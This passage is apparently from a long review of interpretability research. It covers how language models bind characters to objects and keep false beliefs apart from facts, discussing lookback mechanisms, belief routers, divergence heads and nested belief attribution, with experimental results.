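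3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again. By layer 34, copies of their IDs have passed through these two words to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Together they form the pointer "first character, first container", which matches the address at "beer". The model retrieves the payload "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token carries "first drink" but not yet the word "beer". Between layers 52 and 56, "first drink" acts as the pointer in a second lookback. Its address is the same ID at "beer", and its payload is the word itself. This is the answer lookback, and the model then outputs "beer".

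The payload of the binding lookback thus becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. If the question were about Bob and the cup, the pointer would be "first character, second container". No drink in the story has that address, which fits the right answer, "unknown". When the experimenters swapped only the characters' IDs in such a case, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

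### An answer that is wrong in both stories

The most persuasive evidence for these steps comes from an intervention at the last token. The conference slides *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, show a pair of stories used for it. In the first, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the second, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, so the right answer is "coffee" for the first and "tea" for the second.

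The experimenters ran the model on both stories and copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first. The effect depends on what that vector carries:

| Content of the copied vector | Expected answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters for the answer | coffee |
| The names in the question, "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The word "tea" | tea |
| "The first drink" | beer |

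Copying the vector from a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories tested, because by then it had already retrieved the word. Copying it from a layer between 34 and 52 made the model consistently answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied vector carries "first drink", and the first drink in the first story is Bob's beer. A memorised association between Carla, cups and hot drinks could not explain this result.

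Two further experiments tested the earlier steps. In one, the two runs had the same sentences in opposite orders. The experimenters replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the other run. This changed only the information about order, yet the model switched to the other drink when they made the replacements in layers 33 to 38.

The other experiment changed the ordering IDs at the names and containers. Both the address and the pointer come from these IDs. If the model could recompute everything that depended on them, the address and pointer should change together and still match, leaving the answer the same. If the experimenters froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer should change, and the model should retrieve the wrong drink. Both predictions held, which strongly supports the idea that the model makes two copies of the same information.

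### When one character can see the other

In the story so far, each character knows only what they did themselves. Prakash and colleagues then added two sentences saying, for example, that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, so the model has to add some of Carla's knowledge to his.

There is evidence that the model uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback, when one character can observe another. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence describing who can observe whom. It keeps one copy there as the address and moves another to the question and the answer position as the pointer. Matching the two brings information about the observed character to the question, where the model can use it to work out what the observing character knows.

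An example from the slides shows what the visibility ID does. Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model answers "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. In a second story, Carla can observe Bob, and their drinks are tea and water. If the model uses the visibility mechanism, copying the vectors at the visibility sentences from the second story into the first should change the answer to "coffee". The second story contains no coffee, so the drink would have to come from Karen and Max's story, and the copied vectors could only have supplied the fact that the first character sees the second.

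Across the 80 pairs, this kind of copying worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither intervention worked alone, but the two worked together. This is expected if the lookback takes place in layers 24 to 31, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

Prakash and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find that character's drink. They blocked the second visibility sentence's access to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Performance remained low even when they restored access after layer 15, by which point the characters' IDs should already have arrived. The sentence therefore seems to receive something besides the IDs from the earlier text, but the experiments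 used only two characters and do not show exactly what it is.

### Other models and less tidy stories

The same interventions gave the same pattern in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which comes from a different family. In these two models the experimenters copied whole vectors, because they lacked the computing power to narrow the effects down to small sets of directions within the vectors, as they had in Llama-3-70B.

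Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B, the last token carried order information in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, close to the ranges in CausalToM. Signs of a visibility lookback also appeared. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories did not allow all the necessary changes. The model encoded the information along different directions in the two sets of stories. The same steps may apply across kinds of story even though the encoding differs, so a probe trained on one kind might fail on another.

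With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer questions when nobody observed anyone else, but none could answer consistently when the story included statements about who observed whom. The experimenters examined the internals of only Qwen2.5-14B, and only for the easier version, where it used the same binding and answer lookbacks.

Prakash and colleagues have good evidence that the model solves these stories with a systematic procedure, but their experiments have limits. Each experiment used 80 items that the model had answered correctly, so the results reveal little about how it fails. The stories come from a few templates, and the first character always has the first container and the first drink. No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Each one either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so without the visibility sentences,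 the model can answer a question about belief by tracking who filled which container with what. Separate experiments are needed to study how the model keeps a false belief apart from the facts.

### When the list gets longer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups of linked items, such as people and the foods they love. It found that order is a reliable guide to which items belong together only near the two ends of the list. A story with two characters is therefore a favourable case, because each character is either first or last.

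They distinguished three ways of finding an answer. A positional mechanism looks in a numbered place in the list, as with the ordering IDs. A lexical mechanism looks in the group that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that arises because information flows only forwards through the text. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea. The vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later, so a head searching for "tea" would not find Tim there. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forwards to "tea", and retrieves it from there when it processes the question.

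An intervention like the one with beer and coffee can tell the three apart. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first:

| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer to the first text |
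|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

At the start and end of a list of 20, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself. In the middle, it indicated the position only roughly and accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, the model studied most closely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others. Most of the answers that none of the three explained came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated.

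Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the three mechanisms into one formula, which gives a score to each group *i* in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and each w is a weight. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ is greater in the middle of the list, to represent that the positional mechanism is less precise there. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each pick out exactly one group. With fitted weights, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every group as equally likely.

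This narrows what the account of Bob and Carla shows but doesn't overturn it. In the beer and coffee experiment, a purely lexical mechanism would have looked up Carla and given "coffee", the same answer as if there had been no effect. A reflexive pointer would have led to "tea", which does not appear in the first story. The model answered "beer", so position evidently dominated there, though it probably would not in a story with a dozen characters.

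The distance between groups matters as well as their number. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional information for the first half of the list became so blurred that almost none was left, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

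The blurring also occurs when a text changes something it has established. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Gemma models on stories in which someone removes an object from a box. The removal made the model less likely to name that object, as it should, but removals from other boxes also had some effect, apparently depending on their position. With two worked examples in the prompt, most or all of the blurring disappeared. The mechanism a model uses may therefore depend on how the prompt presents the task, so any of these results may fail to hold in ordinary conversations.

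How many links can a model hold at once? Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by meaningless filler and a question about one pair. They measured the number of pairs at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. Among 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, this number grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

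K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

so doubling a model's size raised it by about three quarters. But size is only part of the story. Using a coarser measure on a larger set of models, they found that the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for more recent ones. All of these models are small, so the figures are not limits on the best systems.

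### Links that a model holds but does not use

When a model names the wrong person's drink, it may have lost the link or it may have failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used the same kind of list, with eight pairs, to distinguish these cases. They trained linear probes on the activations of 16 models and looked only at questions that the models had answered wrongly. The probe found the right action word in 29% of these cases for the median model and 65% for the best one, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. The probe's reading changed when the experimenters changed only which noun the question was about, so it was not just picking up a word that stood out in the list.

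They then steered the activations away from the model's answer and towards the one the probe had read, without giving the probe the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. A random direction of the same length corrected far fewer errors. The method also spoiled between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right. Even so, some failures of binding are clearly failures of retrieval. For most wrong answers, however, the probe did not find the right word either, so those links may have been missing altogether.

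### Several facts about one person

Attribution needs more than one link per person, since Priya can believe one thing, say another and want a third. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended their earlier work to texts that give more than one fact about each person. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single tag for "second person" would fit both Austin and Berlin, so it would not distinguish where Jose was born from where he lives.

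In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors at the city names formed something like a grid. One direction in the activations corresponded to the order of the people and another to the order of the relations, so Berlin was in the cell for the second person and the second relation. To test whether the models used this grid, the experimenters moved a city's vector across it. Berlin's score as Jose's home was highest when the vector was in Berlin's own cell and fell as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while random directions had little or no effect.

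Believing, claiming and wanting could be three columns of such a grid, but this is a guess, because the experiments used simpler relations, such as where someone was born or lives. Testing it would be useful because a model that confused the columns could identify the right person and still report what she wants as what she believes.

Linking is harder when two links share a word. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) uses the sentences "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" and "Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks". To work out that Bob prepares drinks, a model has to connect each noun to two people, one as its preparer and the other as its consumer.

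Bogdan and Lindsey found that one token in Qwen3-32B can carry information about two people at once. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, one after another, and trained probes on the vectors at the ends of the sentences. The probes could read the trait of the character being described almost perfectly, and that of the previous character with high accuracy. The two sets of information lay along different directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

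The model used both slots to answer who came after Alice, or to notice that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But it used only the current-entity slot to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though a probe could also read the answer from the prior-entity slot. This may be why many models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, struggled with the sentences about food and drinks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got them right. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these newer models either use the prior-entity slot more fully or have some other way of binding two people to one word.

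## How a model keeps a false belief apart from the facts

To answer questions about Tom's meeting, a model has to link each of the two times to the right message and then choose between the times. The lookback experiments with Bob and Carla don't explain how it chooses, because neither character holds a false belief.

### Reading two points of view from one story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made an early attempt to find both versions of events inside a model. In one of the BigToM stories they used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The experimenters added a statement about the pitcher to the end of each story and labelled it twice, once for whether it was true and once for whether Noor would believe it:

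| Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it if she saw the swap? | Does she believe it if she missed the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes | no |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no | yes |

Across the four combinations, whether a statement is true does not help predict whether Noor believes it. A linear probe also cannot work out her belief by adding separate information about the statement's truth and what she saw, because seeing the swap makes her believe one statement and reject the other. The model itself has to combine the two pieces of information before a linear probe can read her belief.

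Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the activations at the last token. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it. The truth of the statement could be predicted from many heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers. Some heads carried information about both. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similarly separable beliefs in the attention heads of models that process images as well as text.

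To test whether this information affects answers, Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads while Mistral answered questions about what characters believed:

| Steering | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
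| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The most effective direction represents a mismatch between the character's belief and the facts. Steering towards the character's belief alone didn't help, possibly because the model's much stronger signal for the truth overrode it. The method worked less well on a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

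A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers might also fit accidental patterns in the data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. A probe is selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, applied this check to the stories about Noor and similar characters. They tested 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the Llama-2 probes' success on the real labels did not come from fitting noise. The Pythia models' scores for the character's belief were too low for the comparison to be very informative.

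The probe could easily read whether a statement was true. Its accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model, and in most models the information appeared in the first layers. Such a small model is unlikely to follow the story in any depth, so the probe may be detecting something simpler, such as whether the statement mentions the milk that the story named last. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, with an accuracy of about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. The Llama-2 models probably did better because they were trained on nearly seven times as much text. Further training on instructions and human preferences raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but made little difference in the largest one.

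The probes were also less robust for the character's belief than for the truth. Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement, or added an irrelevant statement from another story. Either change generally lowered the probes' accuracy for the character's belief, while accuracy for the truth stayed at around 95% or above. Accuracy for the character's belief improved when the story included an explicit statement of the character's initial belief.

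They then steered the models with the average difference between activations for positive and negative examples:

steering vector = average of (activations with the positive completion − activations with the negative completion)

In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 47% to 91%. The same vector raised the share from 31% to 87% on a different task, inferring a belief from what a character did. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. Its effect may be broader, because it also raised accuracy on true beliefs from 84% to 97%, and in those stories the facts alone give the right answer.

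These experiments show that a model can represent both what a character believes and what is true, and that steering can make it rely more on the character's belief. They do not show how an unsteered model determines which of the two it needs to answer a question.

### A shared store and a choice at the question

Suppose a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The model might mark each colour as believed or real while it processes the text, or it might store both colours in the same way and choose between them when it completes the sentence. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) present evidence for the second arrangement in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their evidence comes from models in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families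 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

Steele and colleagues first looked for the part of the activations that determines the colour in the answer. They ran the model on one text in which Anna believes the cup is blue and on another in which she believes it is red. A training procedure searched for a few directions such that copying only the part of the activations along these directions from the second run into the first changes the answer from "blue" to "red". They call this part of the activations the value slot.

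The slot seems to hold both asserted and derived beliefs. An asserted belief is stated in the text, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". A derived belief has to be inferred by the model, for example when Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see anyone repaint it red. Tom's belief about the meeting is derived, since nobody in the chat mentions it.

To compare the routes, the experimenters found one set of directions using asserted beliefs and another using derived beliefs, then tried each set on the other kind:

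transfer = control over the other kind of belief / control over the kind used to find the directions

A transfer of 0 means that the directions do no better than random ones, and 1 means that they work equally well on both kinds of belief. In base models, which have had no further training on instructions, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, directions found with derived beliefs controlled asserted ones well (0.89), but directions found with asserted beliefs controlled derived ones much less well (0.47). The two sets of eight directions had roughly three in common. "One slot" is therefore a slight simplification, because the two kinds of belief share a core but derived beliefs involve something more.

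That extra part depends on what the character saw. When Steele and colleagues rewrote the text so that the observer saw the other painter, the derived belief changed to the other colour in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the text asserted the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer. This fits the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, although Steele and colleagues changed only the text and did not locate the computation inside the model.

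In a small behavioural test of what GPT-4o-mini does when the two routes conflict, the text first stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then described someone painting it another colour. If the character saw the painting happen, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text repeated the original belief after the character had seen the painting, the model always went back to it. The model seems to weigh what characters see against what the text says they believe, and neither always takes priority.

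In texts that gave both a believed colour and a real one, directions found with questions about Anna's belief moved answers about the cup's real colour 89–95% as much as they moved answers about her belief. Directions found with questions about the real colour also transferred well to questions about belief, at 85% in OLMo-2-7B, for example. If the slot marked its contents as a belief, the belief directions should have had little effect on answers about the real colour. The slot therefore holds a colour without determining whether the model will use it as a belief or as a fact.

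Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the tokens for the two colours in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in every layer from 1 to 28. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model uses the distinction to choose the colour in its answer, but the part of the activations that controls that colour does not rely on this information to tell belief from reality.

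The model chooses between the belief and the fact at the last token of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They found it by running the model on one text and copying in a small part of the activations from another, about a different object in a different colour. Suppose the first text describes a red cup that someone believes is blue, and the question is "The cup is", which the model normally completes with "red". The second text says someone believes a box is green. The answer should change to "green" if the copied part carries a colour, or to "blue" if it carries an instruction to use what someone believes. The model gave the equivalent of "blue" in every case. Copying from a text that stated a fact turned answers about belief into answers about reality.

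Belief and reality have separate routers. Their directions were almost at right angles, and using the wrong router produced at most 28% of the right one's effect. To check that models use these directions in normal operation, the experimenters removed them from otherwise untouched runs. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, as its answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In one model, a router found with the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

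The same arrangement may extend to beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the same value slot for these nested beliefs as for simple ones. The 14-billion-parameter base model used a separate router for them. Each result comes from a single model, so both are suggestive at best.

Removing the routers provides good evidence that models rely on them, but the experiments have two limitations. As a check, the belief router was copied into a question that already asked about belief. This should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it spoiled some of the answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the copied activations differing slightly from those the model normally produces. More importantly, the texts in the router experiments stated both the belief and the fact, whereas in Tom's case and the Sally-Anne task the model has to infer that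 the belief is out of date.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues studied that harder case and compared it with two tasks that involve no minds. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner Bob later drives it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would look for it. The photograph version asks which street appears in a picture of the truck. In the Python version, a program defines *b* either as a separate copy of a list *a*, which keeps its old contents when *a* changes, or as another name for the same list, which changes with it.

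| Task | The old value remains | The value follows the change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice has left when Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python | *b* is a copy of *a* | *b* is another name for *a* |

The experimenters looked for two kinds of attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers of 40 heads. One kind would indicate whether a belief, picture or list no longer matched the current facts, and the other would retrieve the answer. To tell the two kinds apart, they needed pairs of stories that differed either in the answer or in whether the belief, picture or list was out of date, but not in both. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm to Juniper in one story and watch it move from Juniper to Elm in another. The right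 answer is Elm in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first.

They copied the output of one head at a time, at the last token, from one story into the other. In such a pair, a head that carries only the answer "Elm" should have no effect. A head that carries "out of date" should push the model towards Juniper. The score for each head is the change in the model's preference between two answers:

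score = (L_predicted − L_correct) after copying − (L_predicted − L_correct) before copying

Here L is an answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. "Predicted" is the answer the model should move towards if the head carries the property being tested, and "correct" is the right answer to the story that receives the copied output.

The heads that responded to divergence were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to a change of answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated across all 1,920 heads (0.21). When both divergence and the answer changed, the sum of the two sets of scores closely predicted the combined effect, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same separation, and the sum predicted the combined effect slightly better (0.99). The model seems to determine first whether to use the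 old value, and in a later step what that value is.

The divergence scores also correlated across tasks, at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.87 between beliefs and Python. The stories' shared wording alone would not explain why beliefs correlated more strongly with Python than with photographs.

Similar scores could still hide different signals in the same heads. Sahin and colleagues tested this by steering 22 of the divergence heads with directions taken from each task. The table gives the effect as a percentage of what the task's own direction achieved:

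| Questions about | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python lists | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction learned from photographs changed answers about Alice slightly more than one learned from beliefs, which is hard to explain if the heads are specialised for minds. The effect almost vanished when the experimenters assigned the same directions to the wrong heads. But transfer was much weaker between photographs and Python, and from beliefs to Python, so the tasks share only part of the signal.

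Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal leads the later heads to the right street by influencing which street they attend to. They took the average difference in the residual stream between false-belief and true-belief stories. When they added four times that difference to true-belief stories, just before the main answer heads, those heads attended more to the old street than to the new one. In false-belief stories, subtracting the difference had the reverse effect.

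The effect on the model's final answers was smaller. Adding the difference made the model choose the old street in 31% of true-belief stories, but subtracting it made the model choose the new street in only about 5% of false-belief stories. Restoring the answer heads' original queries undid 58% of the shift in preference when the difference was added and 21% when it was subtracted. The signal must therefore affect the answer partly by redirecting attention and partly by other routes.

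In all of the stories, the out-of-date location is also the one mentioned first, so the heads might be following a simple rule such as "use the first place". In the Python task, the experimenters could vary whether information was out of date separately from its position. Patterns in the divergence heads' outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) and only weakly with the item's position. The heads also still affected answers when the experimenters matched the position of the correct answer exactly.

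A further Python experiment suggests that the divergence heads' signal is better described as marking which version to consult than as marking a version "out of date". If only one item in the original list changes, the other items in the copy still match the original. The heads' outputs were related, though fairly weakly, to whether the list was a copy, not to whether the particular item differed. The signal may therefore be active even when both versions give the same answer. By analogy, a question about what Tom thinks might activate it even for the parts of the plan that nobody has changed.

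### Heads for stated beliefs

A third account does identify heads by their role in belief. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of AI agents that proposes explanations of how models work and tests them with experiments. In one of its investigations, the system asked models about facts that they had learned in training. A text might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to say where the final is in reality, or where James thinks it is. (Wang and colleagues call the first kind of question "personal belief", but it measures whether the model gives the fact in spite of what James believes.)

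The system ranked attention heads by how sensitive the right answer was to small changes in each head's parameters, left out those that mattered for plain factual recall, and then switched off the most promising ones. In Pythia-1B, switching off a single head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on what James thinks from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on reality questions only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on reality questions to 21% and raised accuracy on what James thinks to 100%. Switching off randomly chosen heads made little difference. The layer 4 head evidently pushes the answer towards what James thinks, and the other three push it towards the facts.

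Wang and colleagues call them belief heads, but the evidence doesn't show that they are specific to belief. Los Angeles is the only place in the text, so a model can report what James thinks by repeating it. The head in layer 4 may simply help to copy an answer from the text, and the other heads may help to recall one from training. Switching off the layer-4 head barely affected the model's prediction of ordinary text, which suggests that its role is fairly narrow, but that role could still be in copying. A text in which a poster shows the wrong city would help test this. If the head is as important for reporting the city on the poster as for reporting what James thinks, it is not specific to belief.

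The training history is consistent with copying. Pythia-1B became good at reporting James's belief within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and only later learned not to give that belief when asked about reality. Yet Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models performed at chance on the stories about David's wine. The difference makes sense because a model can learn to repeat a stated belief, like James's, long before it can infer an unstated one, like David's.

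The heads may still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise which kind of question a model was processing, then amplified the corresponding heads. This raised net accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but only 8.8 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Telling the model in the prompt which kind of answer to give helped by at most 3.1 points. In larger models, the ability to give the fact despite a stated belief was spread over more heads, with 25 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

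Strong commercial models can fail in the other direction, getting the fact right but misreporting what someone believes. In multiple-choice stress tests, GPT-5.4 always gave the fact correctly despite the stated belief, but it reported the belief correctly only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no trouble with the facts, but they reported the belief correctly only 55% and 69% of the time, respectively.

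### Specialised or general machinery

Sahin and colleagues cite imaging research in which a region of the human brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. The standard interpretation, which some researchers dispute, is that people have a system dedicated to reasoning about minds. If language models had one too, some of their components should matter for beliefs but not for other things that can be out of date.

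So far, the evidence favours general machinery over machinery specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues made the most direct comparison, and the divergence heads they found worked for photographs and lists as well as beliefs. Steele and colleagues found a router that separates belief from reality, but they report in a companion paper that a shared router and the same value slot also serve fictional, counterfactual and temporal contexts, such as what happens in a story or what used to be the case. Wang and colleagues' case for specialisation sounds the strongest, but their experiments did not compare beliefs with anything else.

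The case for general machinery is not conclusive. Sahin and colleagues say that finding shared heads does not rule out other heads that are specific to belief. They also examined only two models, using tasks with a simple, regular structure of one change and two possible answers.

Another reason for caution is that they copied and steered activations at the last token, after the model has processed the whole story. By then the model may already have worked out what Alice saw and what she could infer from it. Machinery specific to minds seems most likely to be involved in those earlier steps, because a photograph has no line of sight and cannot be told over the phone where the truck is now. Steele and colleagues showed that derived beliefs depend on what a character sees, but they have not found the components that make the inference. The model could therefore use general machinery for the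 final choice between the old value and the new, even if the steps leading to it use machinery specific to minds.

Steele's and Sahin's teams used different methods, but their accounts of how the model chooses between the old and the current version agree closely. In both, the model chooses when it reaches the question, and the signal that guides the choice does not contain the answer. Steele's router made the model answer "blue" even though the text it came from mentioned only green. Sahin's divergence signal could come from a photograph or a Python list and still change an answer about Alice. The lookback mechanism similarly separates a pointer from the information it retrieves. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal and the lookback could be parts of one process, in which the signal selects the version and the lookback fetches the word. This is plausible, but nobody has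 yet shown that the router, the divergence signal and the pointer are the same thing in the same model.

### Whose belief it is

A signal that a belief differs from the facts does not identify who holds it. Suppose Priya's meeting was set for 2 when her colleague Dana left the chat. Priya then moved it to 3, Tom left, and she moved it again to 5. Dana still believes the meeting is at 2, and Tom believes it is at 3. A signal that a question concerns an outdated belief rules out 5, but the model must still choose between 2 and 3.

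None of these experiments required that choice. Sahin and colleagues always asked about one person, and each story had only one old location. They point out that with two possible answers, it is hard to distinguish a signal that points to a particular stored value from one that selects the older value. Steele and colleagues likewise compared one person's belief with reality in their router experiments, so the router might represent Anna's belief specifically or just anyone's belief.

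The ordering IDs that link a character to an object could identify whose belief it is. A model would then combine a signal for the old version with a pointer to Tom or Dana. Copying the divergence signal from a question about Tom into a question about Dana could test this. The answer should still be 2 if the signal encodes only that the belief is out of date, but should change to 3 if it also identifies who holds the belief.

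Models sometimes seem not to connect a false belief to the person who holds it. In the wine stories that Rivière and colleagues used, David's false belief also affected a model's answers about Marta. A model would make this mistake if it had an internal signal that someone in the story is out of date but did not tie that signal firmly enough to David. Other explanations are possible, since nobody has looked inside the model while it makes the error.

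## Who said what, and who knows what, in group conversations

In most of the stories so far, a narrator reports what happened and who saw it. A group chat has no narrator and consists almost entirely of claims, so a reader has to work out from them what each person believes. If Tom writes "see you at 3", he may be expressing his own belief that the meeting is at 3. He may instead be joking about an earlier mix-up, or quoting Priya's first message to someone who asked what it said.

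### A claim about somebody else's belief

People also pass on one another's views. Suppose a colleague writes in the chat, "Ana says Ben thinks the deal is dead." The sentence involves three holders, each committed to something different:

| Holder | Ana said this | Ben thinks the deal is dead | The deal is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | committed | not committed | not committed |
| Ana, according to the writer | – | committed | not committed |
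| Ben, according to Ana | – | – | committed |

The writer vouches only for what Ana said, and each row depends on the one above it. If the writer misunderstood Ana, or if Ana is lying, Ben may think the deal is going well. Summarising this as "the deal is dead" states Ben's opinion, reported second-hand, as fact, and summarising it as "Ana thinks the deal is dead" attributes his opinion to Ana. The verb in "Ana realises that the deal is dead" would also commit the writer to the deal being dead, because nobody can realise something false.

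Computational linguists have studied this problem for years as the task of finding who holds what belief about what. One of the first text collections labelled for this task was FactBank, which Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain its labels with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The sentence's author presents it as fact that Trurit said this, but leaves open whether Trurit is phasing out the routers. Trurit, a source nested in the author's text, presents the phasing out as true.

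Murzaku and Rambow gave this task to seven language models without training them on it. The models had to list the events in a sentence, the sources, and each source's commitment to each event. An answer counted only if all three parts matched the human annotation. The score combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the annotators' answers that the model found:

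F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Models did best when a smaller, specially trained model found the events for them first. These are four of the results:

| Model | F1 for the author's commitments | F1 for nested sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 78.9% | 19.2% |
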